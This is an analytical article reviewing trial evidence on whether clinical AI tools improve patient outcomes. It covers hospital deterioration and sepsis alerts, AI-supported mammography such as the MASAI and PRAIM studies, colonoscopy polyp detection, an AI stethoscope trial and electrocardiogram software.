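RWJBarnabas Health, a New Jersey hospital group, aimed to save lives through the same calls. At its 11 hospitals, the highest scores on Epic's index triggered automatic alerts to the rapid response team. Nahass and colleagues studied 23,132 high-risk patients, and Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* summarises their results. The share of stays with a rapid-response call rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, while deaths fell from 23.1% to 18.6%.

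The odds of death were 24% lower in the raw figures and 18% lower after adjustment for patients' risks, so some of the raw fall reflects a change in the patients. The adjusted figure still implies one death avoided for every three or four extra stays with a rapid response call. That would be a remarkably large effect for rapid response teams. *Automated documentation of vital parameters in wards using portable stations* notes that there is no consistent evidence of the teams' effect on outcomes. The fall in deaths may also partly reflect earlier calls for patients who would have had one anyway, and the staff training that came with the system.

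The strongest randomised result is for CONCERN, a model that uses patterns in nurses' record-keeping. Nurses who are worried about a patient check on them more often and write more down. *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, the trial's protocol, describes using those patterns as a warning sign. Investigators randomised 74 hospital units in two health systems, with about 60,000 admissions. NEJM Journal Watch reports that in-hospital mortality was 0.55% on units with the alert and 0.95% on the others, and that stays were shorter on units with the alert. If the alert caused the difference in mortality, it prevented one death for every 250 patients.

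Epic's first sepsis model also detected clinicians' suspicions, but it alerted the same clinicians who already had them. CONCERN alerts colleagues who may not yet share a nurse's worry, which is a plausible way for an alert to help. Still, a fall in deaths of about 40% is very large for software that only redistributes information, and it would be wise to wait for another trial before expecting the same result elsewhere.

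Taj and colleagues did not include CONCERN in their 2026 review, so the review makes the evidence look slightly worse than it is. They found four studies that reported fewer deaths, three of them non-randomised. The fourth was a randomised trial of software that reads electrocardiograms, and most of its effect was in patients the algorithm ranked as high-risk.

An earlier randomised trial shows that an accurate alert can fail to improve outcomes. Bailey and colleagues tested a deterioration alert in 19,116 patients at a US hospital between 2007 and 2011. The alerts were highly specific for later transfer to intensive care and death, according to *Predicting Patient Deterioration*. Sending the alerts to a nurse manager in real time changed neither outcome.

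### What the alerts cost

SCREEN is the best source on harm because it counted complications among all patients, including those who never had sepsis. With screening, patients had 30% higher odds of a new bowel infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, which antibiotics can bring on. They also had 20% higher odds of starting dialysis or similar kidney treatment and 24% higher odds of an emergency call for cardiac arrest. But new infections or colonisations with drug-resistant bacteria became less common.

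Applying the adjusted figures to the rates without screening gives about five fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, seven more patients starting kidney treatment, and one or two more in each of the other two groups. Given those numbers, most people would choose the alert. Some of the extra kidney treatment could be due to patients living long enough to need it when they would otherwise have died. But if the fall in deaths was only an artifact of the statistical model and the harms are real, screening made patients worse off.

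Other studies provide much less evidence about harm. Boussina and colleagues did not measure COMPOSER's effects on patients who turned out not to have sepsis, such as unnecessary antibiotic use. In a separate evaluation of TREWS, clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they assessed, according to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*. The other 62% took up clinicians' time and may have led to some unnecessary treatment.

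Staff time is easier to measure. COMPOSER produced 235 alerts a month, fewer than two per nurse. At Duke University Hospital, a newer deterioration system sends 8.7 notifications a day to the nurse in charge of the response team, according to DIHI, Duke's health innovation institute. A nurse with that job can manage that many, but a ward nurse who answers an alert has to leave another patient. None of the studies above measured what happened to that other patient.

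### The model or the team?

Hospitals install a model as part of a larger package of alerts and staff routines. *From compute to care* describes how CHARTwatch, a deterioration system at a Toronto hospital, pages doctors and the charge nurse in real time, updates risk groups every hour in the tool doctors use to hand over patients, and emails the charge nurses twice a day. The CHARTwatch evaluation compared the change over time in 13,649 admissions to wards that got the system with the change in 8,470 admissions elsewhere. Kosmidis, Vlachopoulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* that even a perfect comparison of this kind measures the effect of the whole package. Across the ten evaluations they reviewed, researchers often reported fewer deaths or escalations, but several of the controlled estimates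 showed no effect or were imprecise.

Simple alerts offer a rough way to separate the two. The National Early Warning Score (NEWS) adds up points for vital signs, and a nurse can calculate it on paper. *Does the use of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS or NEWS2)*, a 2026 review, pooled 11 studies of the score's effect on deaths. Eight of them were uncontrolled before-and-after studies.

| What triggers the response | Main design | Deaths relative to no alert |
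|---|---|---|
| COMPOSER, machine learning | Before and after, against a projection | 0.83 |
| Kaiser Permanente, machine learning | Staggered rollout | 0.84 |
| RWJBarnabas, Epic's index | Before and after | 0.82 (odds ratio) |
| NEWS, points added by hand | Mostly before and after | 0.79 (odds ratio) |
| Manual sepsis alerts in emergency departments | Observational | 0.86 |
| SCREEN, three-part rule | Stepped-wedge trial | 0.85 |
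| CONCERN, machine learning | Cluster-randomised trial | 0.58 (unadjusted) |

Apart from CONCERN, the estimates lie between 0.79 and 0.86, whether the trigger is a neural network, a score added up on paper or an announcement. The interval for manual alerts, 0.68 to 1.07, includes 1, meaning no effect. The studies can't be ranked against one another because they cover different patients, but if machine learning were responsible for most of the benefit, the simple alerts should look clearly worse. The similar estimates probably reflect both the benefit of getting staff to respond to a warning and a bias shared by the non-randomised studies that makes almost any new alert look good.

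Better prediction should still help a little. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* compared six scores on 362,926 patient encounters. NEWS beat Epic's deterioration index, with a positive predictive value at least 20% higher in relative terms. A machine-learning model called eCART beat both, and its positive predictive value was more than 60% higher than that of Epic's index. At the high-risk threshold, the median warning time was one hour for Epic's index, eight for NEWS and 11 for eCART. A response team that used eCART would make fewer unnecessary visits and arrive earlier, but a comparison of accuracy cannot establish how many more patients would survive.

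At RWJBarnabas, the senior author credited the fall in deaths to "the partnership around the algorithm". To test that, hospitals would have to keep the response team the same and randomise wards to call it using either NEWS or a machine-learning model. A trial of new risk scores that began in February 2026 aims to enrol 150,000 patients at eight sites. It will not answer the question because its primary outcome is how soon staff measure a patient's vital signs after the score rises, according to Syfrah, which republishes trial registrations.

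## Does AI improve cancer screening?

The evidence for AI in breast screening is much better than the evidence for sepsis alerts. In a trial of more than 100,000 Swedish women, radiologists using AI did far less mammogram reading without missing more cancers. They also found more cancers, but it isn't yet clear how many of those would have harmed the women. In colonoscopy, AI helps doctors find more precancerous growths, but expert panels disagree about whether finding more of them is worthwhile.

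### The first computer aids for mammograms

In 1998 the FDA approved the first computer-aided detection program for mammograms (breast X-rays), which marked suspicious spots for a radiologist to look at again. Freer and Ulissey (2001, *Screening Mammography with Computer-aided Detection*) read 12,860 mammograms at a Texas breast centre, first without the marks and then with them. With the marks, they found 49 cancers instead of 41, an increase of 19.5%. Medicare began paying extra for the software, and by 2008 radiologists used it for about three-quarters of the screening mammograms Medicare covered.

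Two much larger studies found no gain in accuracy. In *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography*, Fenton and colleagues (2007) studied 429,345 mammograms from 43 US facilities, seven of which installed the software between 1998 and 2002. At those seven, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% after installation, and biopsies rose by about 20%. The number of cancers found per 1,000 mammograms hardly changed, from 4.15 to 4.20.

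*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman et al., 2015) covered 625,625 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009. Sensitivity was 85.3% with computer-aided detection software and 87.3% without it, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way. Radiologists who read mammograms both with and without the software had lower sensitivity when they used it.

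The design of the Texas study helps explain why its result was so different. When a radiologist reads a mammogram alone and then reviews it with the software's marks, the review can only add to the number of cancers found. If the radiologist searches less carefully the first time because the software will check, it appears to help even more. Neither of the large studies was randomised, but they compared the whole screening process with and without the software, which is the comparison that matters to the women being screened.

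### How the Swedish trial worked

Modern programs learn from images instead of following hand-written rules, and they are more accurate than the old ones. The best test of them is MASAI, the Swedish trial of Transpara. European programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram, and MASAI used AI to decide which mammograms needed both. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, describe how it randomised 105,934 women at four sites to the usual double reading or to this procedure:

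1. Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.
3. The radiologists could see the score from the start. After reading the images, they switched on marks that showed suspicious areas on mammograms scoring 8 or more.
4. They were under instructions to recall women with scores in roughly the top 1% for further tests, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

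The investigators showed radiologists the score first to make them more suspicious of high-scoring mammograms and less suspicious of the rest. The radiologists still often overruled the software, and recalled only 39% of the women in the top group.

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
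| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44% less reading and found 29% more cancers (95% interval 9% to 51%), with almost no increase in false alarms.

### No worse, but not proven better

The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, because finding more cancers at screening does not show that screening missed fewer dangerous ones. Interval cancers are those that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. They are often more aggressive than cancers found at screening. By one estimate, radiologists could have spotted 20% to 30% of them on the previous mammogram.

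MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. The margin was 20%, so the investigators had to rule out an interval cancer rate with AI that was 1.20 times the usual rate or higher. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without:

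ratio = (82 / 53,043) ÷ (93 / 52,872) = 0.88 (95% interval 0.65 to 1.18)

The upper end is below 1.20, so the AI procedure narrowly passed. With 84 interval cancers in the AI group instead of 82, the upper end would have been about 1.21 and the procedure would have failed.

The result is compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so it does not show that AI reduces them. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, with a range from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear about 41% of the time. A trial would need about 1.2 million women to have an 80% chance of confirming a true 12% reduction.

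Many reports presented the 12% reduction as established. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), which credits *The Lancet*, states that AI "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12% in the years following". Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* and ScreenPoint Medical's *What MASAI reinforces about AI in USA screening mammography* also give the figure without its uncertainty. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, correctly states that the reduction was not statistically significant.

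The same reports mention 27% fewer interval cancers of aggressive subtypes (43 versus 59). A rough 95% interval for the ratio is 0.49 to 1.08, so chance could explain this difference too. A reduction in interval cancers overall is still more likely than an increase, and the best single estimate is 12%.

Sensitivity rose by more than chance would easily explain. But the trial calculated it as the cancers found at screening divided by the sum of those and interval cancers, so it rises whenever screening finds more cancers, even if interval cancers don't fall. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would have been 338 / 431, or 78.4%. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore comes from the extra cancers found at screening, and the value of that part depends on whether those cancers mattered.

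### The German study and other programmes

PRAIM followed 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites, where radiologists chose whether to use an AI program called Vara. The software tagged 57% of mammograms as normal. If a radiologist judged a mammogram normal but the software rated it highly suspicious, a "safety net" feature showed the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to look again. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports 6.7 cancers found per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6% (5.7% to 30.8%), with no rise in recalls. Some of the researchers worked for Vara's maker.

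Those figures depend heavily on statistical adjustment. Some radiologists used the AI viewer to read the mammograms the AI had tagged normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest, which put more of the suspicious cases in the comparison group. Before adjustment, the AI group had only 8% more cancers detected per 1,000 women, and 16% more recalls. The researchers had to change their analysis plan when they discovered this practice. Adjusting for it was right, and a check with a made-up intervention showed almost no effect, as it should. The estimate is still less secure than one from a randomised trial.

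The safety net led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues write that radiologists would otherwise have missed these cancers, but that is probably too strong, because a second radiologist read many of the same mammograms without AI. Radiologists found 20 cancers in mammograms that the software had tagged as normal.

A Spanish trial of 31,301 women let AI clear low-risk mammograms without a human reader. Radiologists read about a third of the mammograms, according to Allegretto in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. According to the abstract reproduced by the French Institut national du cancer, the strategy cut workload by 63.6% and found 15.2% more cancers. Recalls also rose by 14.8%, and the strategy failed its non-inferiority test on that measure. In the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, AI replaced one of the two radiologists.

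| Study | Comparison | Role of the AI | Cancers found | Recalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI, Sweden | Randomised | Chooses one or two readers, marks suspicious areas | +29% | +8% (not significant) |
| PRAIM, Germany | Radiologists chose | Tags normal mammograms, prompts a second look | +18% | −3% (not significant) |
| Spanish trial | Both methods on the same women | Clears low-risk mammograms alone | +15% | +15% |
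| ScreenTrustCAD, Sweden | Both methods on the same women | Replaces one radiologist | +4% | −4% |

Reading the same women's scans with and without AI is an efficient way to compare how many cancers each method finds at screening. This design cannot show whether AI reduces interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds, because each woman benefits from whichever method finds her cancer.

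An evaluation at NHS Grampian in Scotland found 10.4% more cancers with AI, according to Times Higher Education's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent* (2026). The investigators included staff of the software's developer. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that a Google system flagged a quarter of the interval cancers in old mammograms from five English screening services. When the researchers ran the system on current mammograms at 12 sites, without letting it affect care, they had to reset its threshold because of distribution shift.

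AI can also help choose who gets a more sensitive test. The ScreenTrustMRI trial covered women with normal mammograms whom AI rated as high-risk. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports that the rate of "early detection failure" was more than five times lower among those who had an additional MRI scan than among those who didn't. This is good evidence that MRI helps the women the software selects. It doesn't show that the software selects them better than another method would, because AI had rated everyone in the comparison as high-risk.

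### Why more cancers may not mean fewer deaths

Overdiagnosis means finding a cancer that would never have caused symptoms or death. The biopsy result is correct, but the woman has surgery, and perhaps radiotherapy and years of worry, without benefit. Neither she nor her doctor can tell that the treatment was unnecessary, because nobody can know what would have happened without it.

The main concern is ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells still confined to a milk duct, which become invasive in only some cases. In PRAIM, detection of these in situ cancers rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women, which was more than half of the total increase in cancers detected. Detection of invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, which could be due to chance.

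The 76 extra cancers found in MASAI look more worth finding. Of these, 53 were invasive, and low-grade in situ cancers did not increase. Hernström and colleagues conclude that AI helps find cancers that matter. But 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were grade I, which usually grows most slowly, so some overdiagnosis is still possible.

Randomisation should have given the two groups about the same number of women with cancer, yet by the end of follow-up doctors had diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other. Apart from any due to chance, the extra 65 were either found earlier than they would have been without AI or would never have been diagnosed without it. If most were found early, the AI group should have fewer cancers than the other group at later screening rounds, and if it doesn't, many were probably overdiagnosed.

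Finding a cancer earlier may not save the patient's life. Suppose a woman's cancer will kill her at 75 whatever doctors do. She survives for five years after diagnosis if they find it when she is 70, and for eight if they find it when she is 67. The earlier diagnosis doesn't extend her life, and she spends three more years as a patient.

Comparing deaths from breast cancer would settle whether AI improves screening, but they are too rare for a trial the size of MASAI to detect a difference. The UK screens about 2.1 million women a year and prevents about 1,300 deaths, or one for every 1,600 women screened, according to the UK government's *World leading AI trial to tackle breast cancer launched*. If AI increased that benefit by a tenth, it would prevent about three more deaths among the 53,043 women in MASAI's AI group, far too few to detect. A review of research up to 2025, *Ten Years of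 Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, found no trial that had reported on deaths.

### Is the saved reading enough?

The reduced workload is the best-established benefit, and it may be reason enough for a programme short of radiologists to adopt AI. But the 44% cut in readings saves fewer hours than one might expect. Radiologists in PRAIM spent an average of 39 seconds on a mammogram tagged normal. At that speed, the 48,444 readings that MASAI avoided would have taken about 525 hours, or about three months of one radiologist's time, over a trial that enrolled women for 20 months. The software also costs money, and the extra recalls take up staff time.

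The saving also depends on having a second reader to remove. In the United States one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so clinics there could not expect the same saving. Other programmes may also get different results because MASAI used one AI system and one make of mammography machine, and most of its radiologists were experienced.

Many Swedish regions have started using AI in screening, according to Lund University. England is first running another large trial, EDITH, which began in November 2026 and is due to include nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). At least one radiologist will still read every mammogram, according to Zhang's *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* (Xinhua, 2026). England screens women every three years, which leaves more time for interval cancers to appear and should make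 a difference easier to detect if the trial counts them. The Royal College of Radiologists' *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* welcomes the trial but warns that it won't fix the immediate shortage of radiologists.

### Polyp detection in colonoscopy

During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for polyps. Some polyps are adenomas, growths that can slowly turn into cancer, and removing them prevents some cancers. Polyp-marking software draws a box on the live video around anything that looks like a polyp, and the doctor decides what to do about it. Researchers usually judge the software by the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

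*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, identifies colonoscopy and breast screening as the uses of AI with the strongest evidence of benefit. In *Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Colonoscopy for Polyp Detection*, Soleymanjahi and colleagues (2024) pooled 44 randomised trials with 36,201 participants. The adenoma detection rate was 44.7% with AI assistance and 36.7% without it.

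Most of the additional adenomas were small, and small adenomas seldom become cancer. The detection rate for advanced growths, which are the most likely to become cancer, rose only from 11.5% to 12.7%. In a Spanish trial of 3,213 people with a positive stool test, doctors found advanced growths in 34.8% of those examined with the software and 34.6% of those examined without it (Mangas-Sanjuan and colleagues, 2023). Doctors who use the software also remove more harmless polyps.

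Results in routine use have been weaker. Ladabaum and colleagues (2023) found no improvement when Stanford introduced the software without asking doctors to change how they worked. Patel, Mori and colleagues (2024), in *Lack of Effectiveness of Computer Aided Detection for Colorectal Neoplasia*, pooled eight non-randomised studies and found a ratio of adenoma detection rates of 1.11 (0.97 to 1.28). That range includes both no effect and the 1.21 from the randomised trials, so the two sets of studies may not conflict. Doctors in a trial know that someone is counting the polyps they find, and may pay more attention to the boxes than they would in routine use.

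The case for the software depends on a link between adenoma detection and later cancer. Corley and colleagues (2014), in *Adenoma Detection Rate and Risk of Colorectal Cancer and Death*, studied 136 doctors and found that each additional percentage point in a doctor's detection rate was associated with a 3% lower risk of cancer in that doctor's patients. If the link held for AI, a gain of eight points would cut cancers by about a fifth. But doctors who find more adenomas may also be better at removing them completely, and software that points out small polyps doesn't teach that skill. Relying on the software may even make doctors worse at finding polyps without it.

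In 2025 three guideline panels reviewed much the same evidence on AI software for colonoscopy and reached different conclusions. A panel convened by the *BMJ* made a weak recommendation against using the software, the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy made a weak recommendation for it, and the American Gastroenterological Association made no recommendation either way. The American panel used a model that estimated that, for every 10,000 people screened, the software would prevent 11 cancers and two deaths over ten years but lead to 635 more follow-up colonoscopies.

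The software would lead to about 58 extra colonoscopies for each cancer prevented. Some patients would accept that and others would not, so panels can agree on the numbers and still disagree about whether to recommend the software. The numbers are uncertain because they come from a model rather than a count of actual cancers. The model put the ten-year risk of cancer at 82 in 10,000 without the software and 71 in 10,000 with it. Confirming a difference that small would take a trial that followed about 200,000 people for ten years.

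## Why can a tool detect disease accurately and leave patients no better off?

An accurate tool doesn't help patients if clinicians stop using it, ignore its results or would have found the same disease anyway. An extra diagnosis helps only if it leads to treatment that changes the outcome. In a British trial of an AI stethoscope, most practices rarely used the device or stopped using it, and diagnoses of heart disease did not rise. Software that reads electrocardiograms has done better, partly because it requires less of doctors, and in one trial it reduced deaths.

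### The AI-stethoscope trial

In heart failure, the heart pumps too weakly or fills too poorly to meet the body's needs. Pillay writes in *The Algorithm Is Not Enough!* that more than 70% of UK cases are diagnosed only after an emergency admission, although half of those patients had already seen a family doctor with symptoms. The American company Eko Health makes a stethoscope meant to detect the condition sooner. It records heart sounds and a simple electrocardiogram for 15 seconds. Three algorithms then check for a weakly pumping heart, valve disease and atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke), and give a yes-or-no answer for each.

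Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026), in *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, randomised 205 general practices. Staff at 96 practices, with 701,933 registered patients, received the stethoscopes and training, while the other 109, with 851,242 patients, continued usual care. After 12 months, the rate of new heart-failure diagnoses in the practices with the device was 0.94 times the rate in the others (95% interval 0.86 to 1.02), and diagnoses had not shifted from hospitals to the community. Hinze, in *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined*, reports no significant rise in diagnoses of atrial fibrillation or valve disease either.

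The device had little chance to make a difference because clinicians seldom used it. Under the trial's protocol, they chose whether to use it, and 972 clinicians recorded 12,725 examinations, or about 13 each. That is fewer than one examination for every 50 registered patients. Pillay reports that five practices made 34% of the recordings, and that nearly 40% of practices had stopped using the device by the twelfth month. News coverage also gives a figure of 70%, but this includes practices that still used the device infrequently, according to Digital Health's *AI stethoscope study published in The Lancet* (2026).

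The reasons were that clinicians had to type the results into the patient's record themselves and sometimes struggled to get a clean signal. When researchers asked what would most increase use, clinicians ranked a connection to the record system above payment. Medcalf, in *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, quotes one of the investigators, who blamed the same extra steps.

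The device's accuracy in ordinary practice is less certain. Hinze describes a separate study of 357 older patients, only 13 of whom had valve disease. The device detected 12 of those cases (92%), and a traditional stethoscope detected six (46%). Trained study coordinators, not family doctors, used the AI device, and several of the researchers had worked for Eko. In the British trial, about two-thirds of the patients the device flagged for heart failure did not have it, according to Galvin (2025), in *AI stethoscope can detect heart conditions in just 15 seconds*.

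### The effect when offered and the effect when used

Kelshiker and colleagues also compared patients who had an AI-stethoscope examination with similar patients from the other practices, and got a very different result. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* reports the same kind of gap in a trial of software that identifies people likely to have undiagnosed atrial fibrillation so that English clinics can invite them for testing.

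| Tool and diagnosis | Everyone offered it, against usual care | Those who used it, against usual care |
|---|---|---|
| AI stethoscope, heart failure | 0.94 (0.86–1.02) | 2.33 (1.28–4.26) |
| AI stethoscope, atrial fibrillation | No significant rise | 3.45 (2.24–5.32) |
| AI stethoscope, valve disease | No significant rise | 1.92 (1.09–3.40) |
| Screening software, atrial fibrillation and related rhythms | 1.15 (0.77–1.73) | 2.24 (1.31–3.73) |

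(The stethoscope figures are ratios of diagnosis rates, and those for the screening software are odds ratios.)

The middle column is an intention-to-treat analysis, which compares patients by the group their practice was assigned to, whether or not the tool was used. Practices were assigned the stethoscope at random, so patients in the two groups should have been similar. Randomisation doesn't ensure this in the right-hand column, because doctors chose whom to examine. They are more likely to listen to the heart of someone who is breathless than of someone with a sore knee, and breathless people more often have heart failure.

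Suppose, with invented numbers, that doctors diagnose heart failure in 3% of breathless patients and 1% of other patients, whether or not they use the device. If 80% of the patients examined with the device are breathless but only 20% of the comparison group are, doctors will diagnose heart failure in 2.6% of the first group and 1.4% of the second. The device will appear to raise diagnoses by 86% even though it had no effect.

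The researchers tried to prevent this by matching patients on recorded characteristics. But the biostatistician Thomas Lumley points out in StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026) that patients qualified for the comparison group by having a face-to-face consultation, even if it didn't include a heart examination. The researchers could also link records for only about half of the examined patients. A reader notes in a comment on the article that the examined patients were older and had more high blood pressure and kidney disease. Matching can account for recorded differences like these, but perhaps not for a doctor's hunch that something is wrong with the heart.

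The two heart-failure results are also hard to reconcile numerically. Medcalf reports 1,342 new diagnoses in the practices with the device. Dividing by 0.94 suggests that they would have made about 1,430 without it, or two for every 1,000 patients. The upper end of the main interval, 1.02, allows about 30 extra diagnoses. If the 12,725 examinations were all of different people with three times the average risk, doctors would have diagnosed about 78 of them anyway. Multiplying that number by 2.33 would add about 100 diagnoses, far more than the main result allows. Multiplying it by 1.28, the bottom of the users' interval, would add about 22, which is within the limit.

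This calculation is rough because some examinations came late in the year, leaving little time for a diagnosis. Still, it suggests that the device's true effect on the patients examined was much smaller than 2.33, and that selection explains much of the difference.

A health service deciding whether to buy the stethoscope needs the intention-to-treat result, because it can pay for devices and training, as this trial did, but can't assume that doctors will keep using the devices. The effect among users matters for deciding whether to connect the device to the record system and try again. Researchers could measure that effect without selection bias by randomising patients after the doctor has decided to examine the heart, so that both groups include only people a doctor thought worth examining.

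The researchers presented the more flattering result, from the users' analysis, at a conference in August 2025, after the trial had finished, and news reports said that the device doubled diagnoses of heart failure. The intention-to-treat result followed in *The Lancet* in January 2026. StatsChat credits the researchers with putting that result first in the paper. The company's announcement, Eko Health's *The Lancet Publishes TRICORDER Study* (2026), omits it. The announcement leads with the 2.3-fold increase and quotes the senior investigator as saying that AI can "improve population-level outcomes", although the trial found no such improvement.

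### Images, queues and ignored alerts

Google's eye-screening software ran into trouble at an earlier step when clinics in Thailand began using it. It looks for diabetic retinopathy in photographs of the retina, and had matched specialists in tests on stored images. For *A human-centered evaluation of a deep learning system*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed nurses using it at 11 clinics. The software rejected 21% of 1,838 photographs as too poor to grade, often because the nurses had no properly dark room to take them in. At one clinic with a slow connection, each upload took 60 to 90 seconds, which held up the queue.

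Refusing to grade a bad photograph is safer than guessing, but a rejected photograph meant a referral to a specialist, which for some patients required a long journey and time off work. Some nurses therefore discouraged patients from taking part. In a trial in Rwanda, however, patients were more likely to go to their referral appointment if software gave them a result immediately than if they had to wait for a clinician to grade the photographs, according to Han, Acosta and colleagues (2024), in *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*.

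CT triage software, such as the tool for blood clots in the lung described in the opening section, moves suspicious scans to the top of the radiologist's list. The time saved depends on the length of the list. If four scans are waiting and each takes five minutes, moving the last one to the front saves 15 minutes, but if only one scan is waiting, the software saves no time. An earlier report helps the patient only if waiting for it was delaying treatment. It may not speed up care if the emergency doctor has already looked at the scan and started treatment, or if the patient is waiting for a bed.

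The evidence on time savings is mixed even before treatment is considered. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* (Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which 67% of studies of AI in medical imaging reported faster processing, but the pooled analyses found no significant effect.

Stroke alerts have had more success. When a clot blocks a large artery in the brain, doctors can often remove it through a tube passed up from the groin, but brain tissue dies during any delay. A US stepped-wedge trial introduced software that checks CT scans for these blockages and alerts staff through a mobile app. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care* (Ong, Ang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the time from arrival to the start of the procedure fell by 11.2 minutes (4.2 to 18.2). In a Taiwanese trial with 43,234 patients, software that detected heart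 attacks on electrocardiograms cut the time from arrival to reopening the artery by 14 minutes.

In both cases a team was ready to act on the alert, and the treatment works better when doctors give it sooner. The stroke trial had only 243 patients, too few to show reliably whether treating patients 11 minutes sooner left fewer of them disabled, but there is good reason to expect some benefit.

An alert may also reach the right person and change nothing. In a Danish trial, software analysed emergency calls and alerted dispatchers when a caller seemed to be describing a cardiac arrest. Dispatchers recognised 93.7% of arrests with the alerts and 90.5% without them, a difference that chance could explain. Ceccarelli and colleagues attribute this to dispatchers ignoring the alerts. But the alerts could only have helped with the roughly one in ten arrests that dispatchers missed without them, and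 the software's sensitivity was 85%, lower than that of the unaided dispatchers.

In a US trial covering 288,832 clinical interactions, software that searched for diagnoses missing from patients' records led to 4.6 times as many additions as usual practice. But clinicians accepted only 22% of its alerts, and measures of the quality of care did not improve. In a smaller trial, software cut the time doctors spent reviewing the record of a child with asthma from 11.3 minutes to 3.5, but the children had about as many asthma attacks as before. Saving that time benefits doctors, so the result is disappointing only if the software was meant to prevent attacks.

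### Electrocardiograms and deaths

Software that reads electrocardiograms avoids the stethoscope's main problem because it can use recordings already made for other reasons. The EAGLE trial, mentioned in the opening section, randomised 120 primary care teams in the United States and found that such software increased new diagnoses of a weakly pumping heart. According to *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction*, after a positive result the doctor received an email suggesting an echocardiogram (an ultrasound scan of the heart), and the report appeared in the patient's record. Doctors who neither ordered the scan nor gave a reason for declining got another email.

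*The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* reports that teams with the software did not order significantly more echocardiograms than the others, so they probably found more cases because they scanned people who were more likely to have the disease. Pillay attributes the difference between EAGLE's results and the stethoscope's to EAGLE's place in the normal workflow. That is plausible, but the trials also differed in their patients and health systems, and the reminder emails may have contributed as much as the link to the record.

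A Taiwanese trial went further and measured deaths. It randomised 15,965 hospital patients under the care of 39 doctors. The software used electrocardiograms to estimate each patient's risk of death, rather than to detect a particular disease, and warned doctors about high-risk patients in the intervention group. Taj and colleagues report that 3.6% of the intervention group died within 90 days, compared with 4.3% of the other patients, or about one fewer death for every 140 patients.

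There are good reasons to take this reduction in deaths seriously. Knowing which group a patient was in could not have led anyone to misjudge whether the patient had died. Most of the reduction was in patients with high-risk electrocardiograms, as expected if the warnings caused it. Their risk of death was 31% lower (10% to 47%). High-risk patients whose doctors got the warnings also received more intensive care, according to the trial's report in *Nature Medicine* (2024). The same doctors treated both groups, so anything they learned from the warnings and applied to everyone would have made the difference smaller.

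But the result only just reached statistical significance. The hazard ratio for all patients was 0.83 (confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99), and a few more deaths in the intervention group would have raised the upper end of the interval above 1. It also isn't clear which part of the extra care saved lives, so another hospital wouldn't know what to copy apart from the software.

Another Taiwanese trial, *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, tested warnings about a weakly pumping heart in 13,631 patients. New diagnoses rose by half, according to Ong and colleagues, but deaths within 30 days did not differ (hazard ratio 1.00, 0.84 to 1.17). The result is compatible with the other trial's, since the intervals overlap and 30 days is little time for heart-failure treatment to prevent deaths. Still, it shows that diagnoses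 can rise substantially without a detectable effect on 30-day survival.

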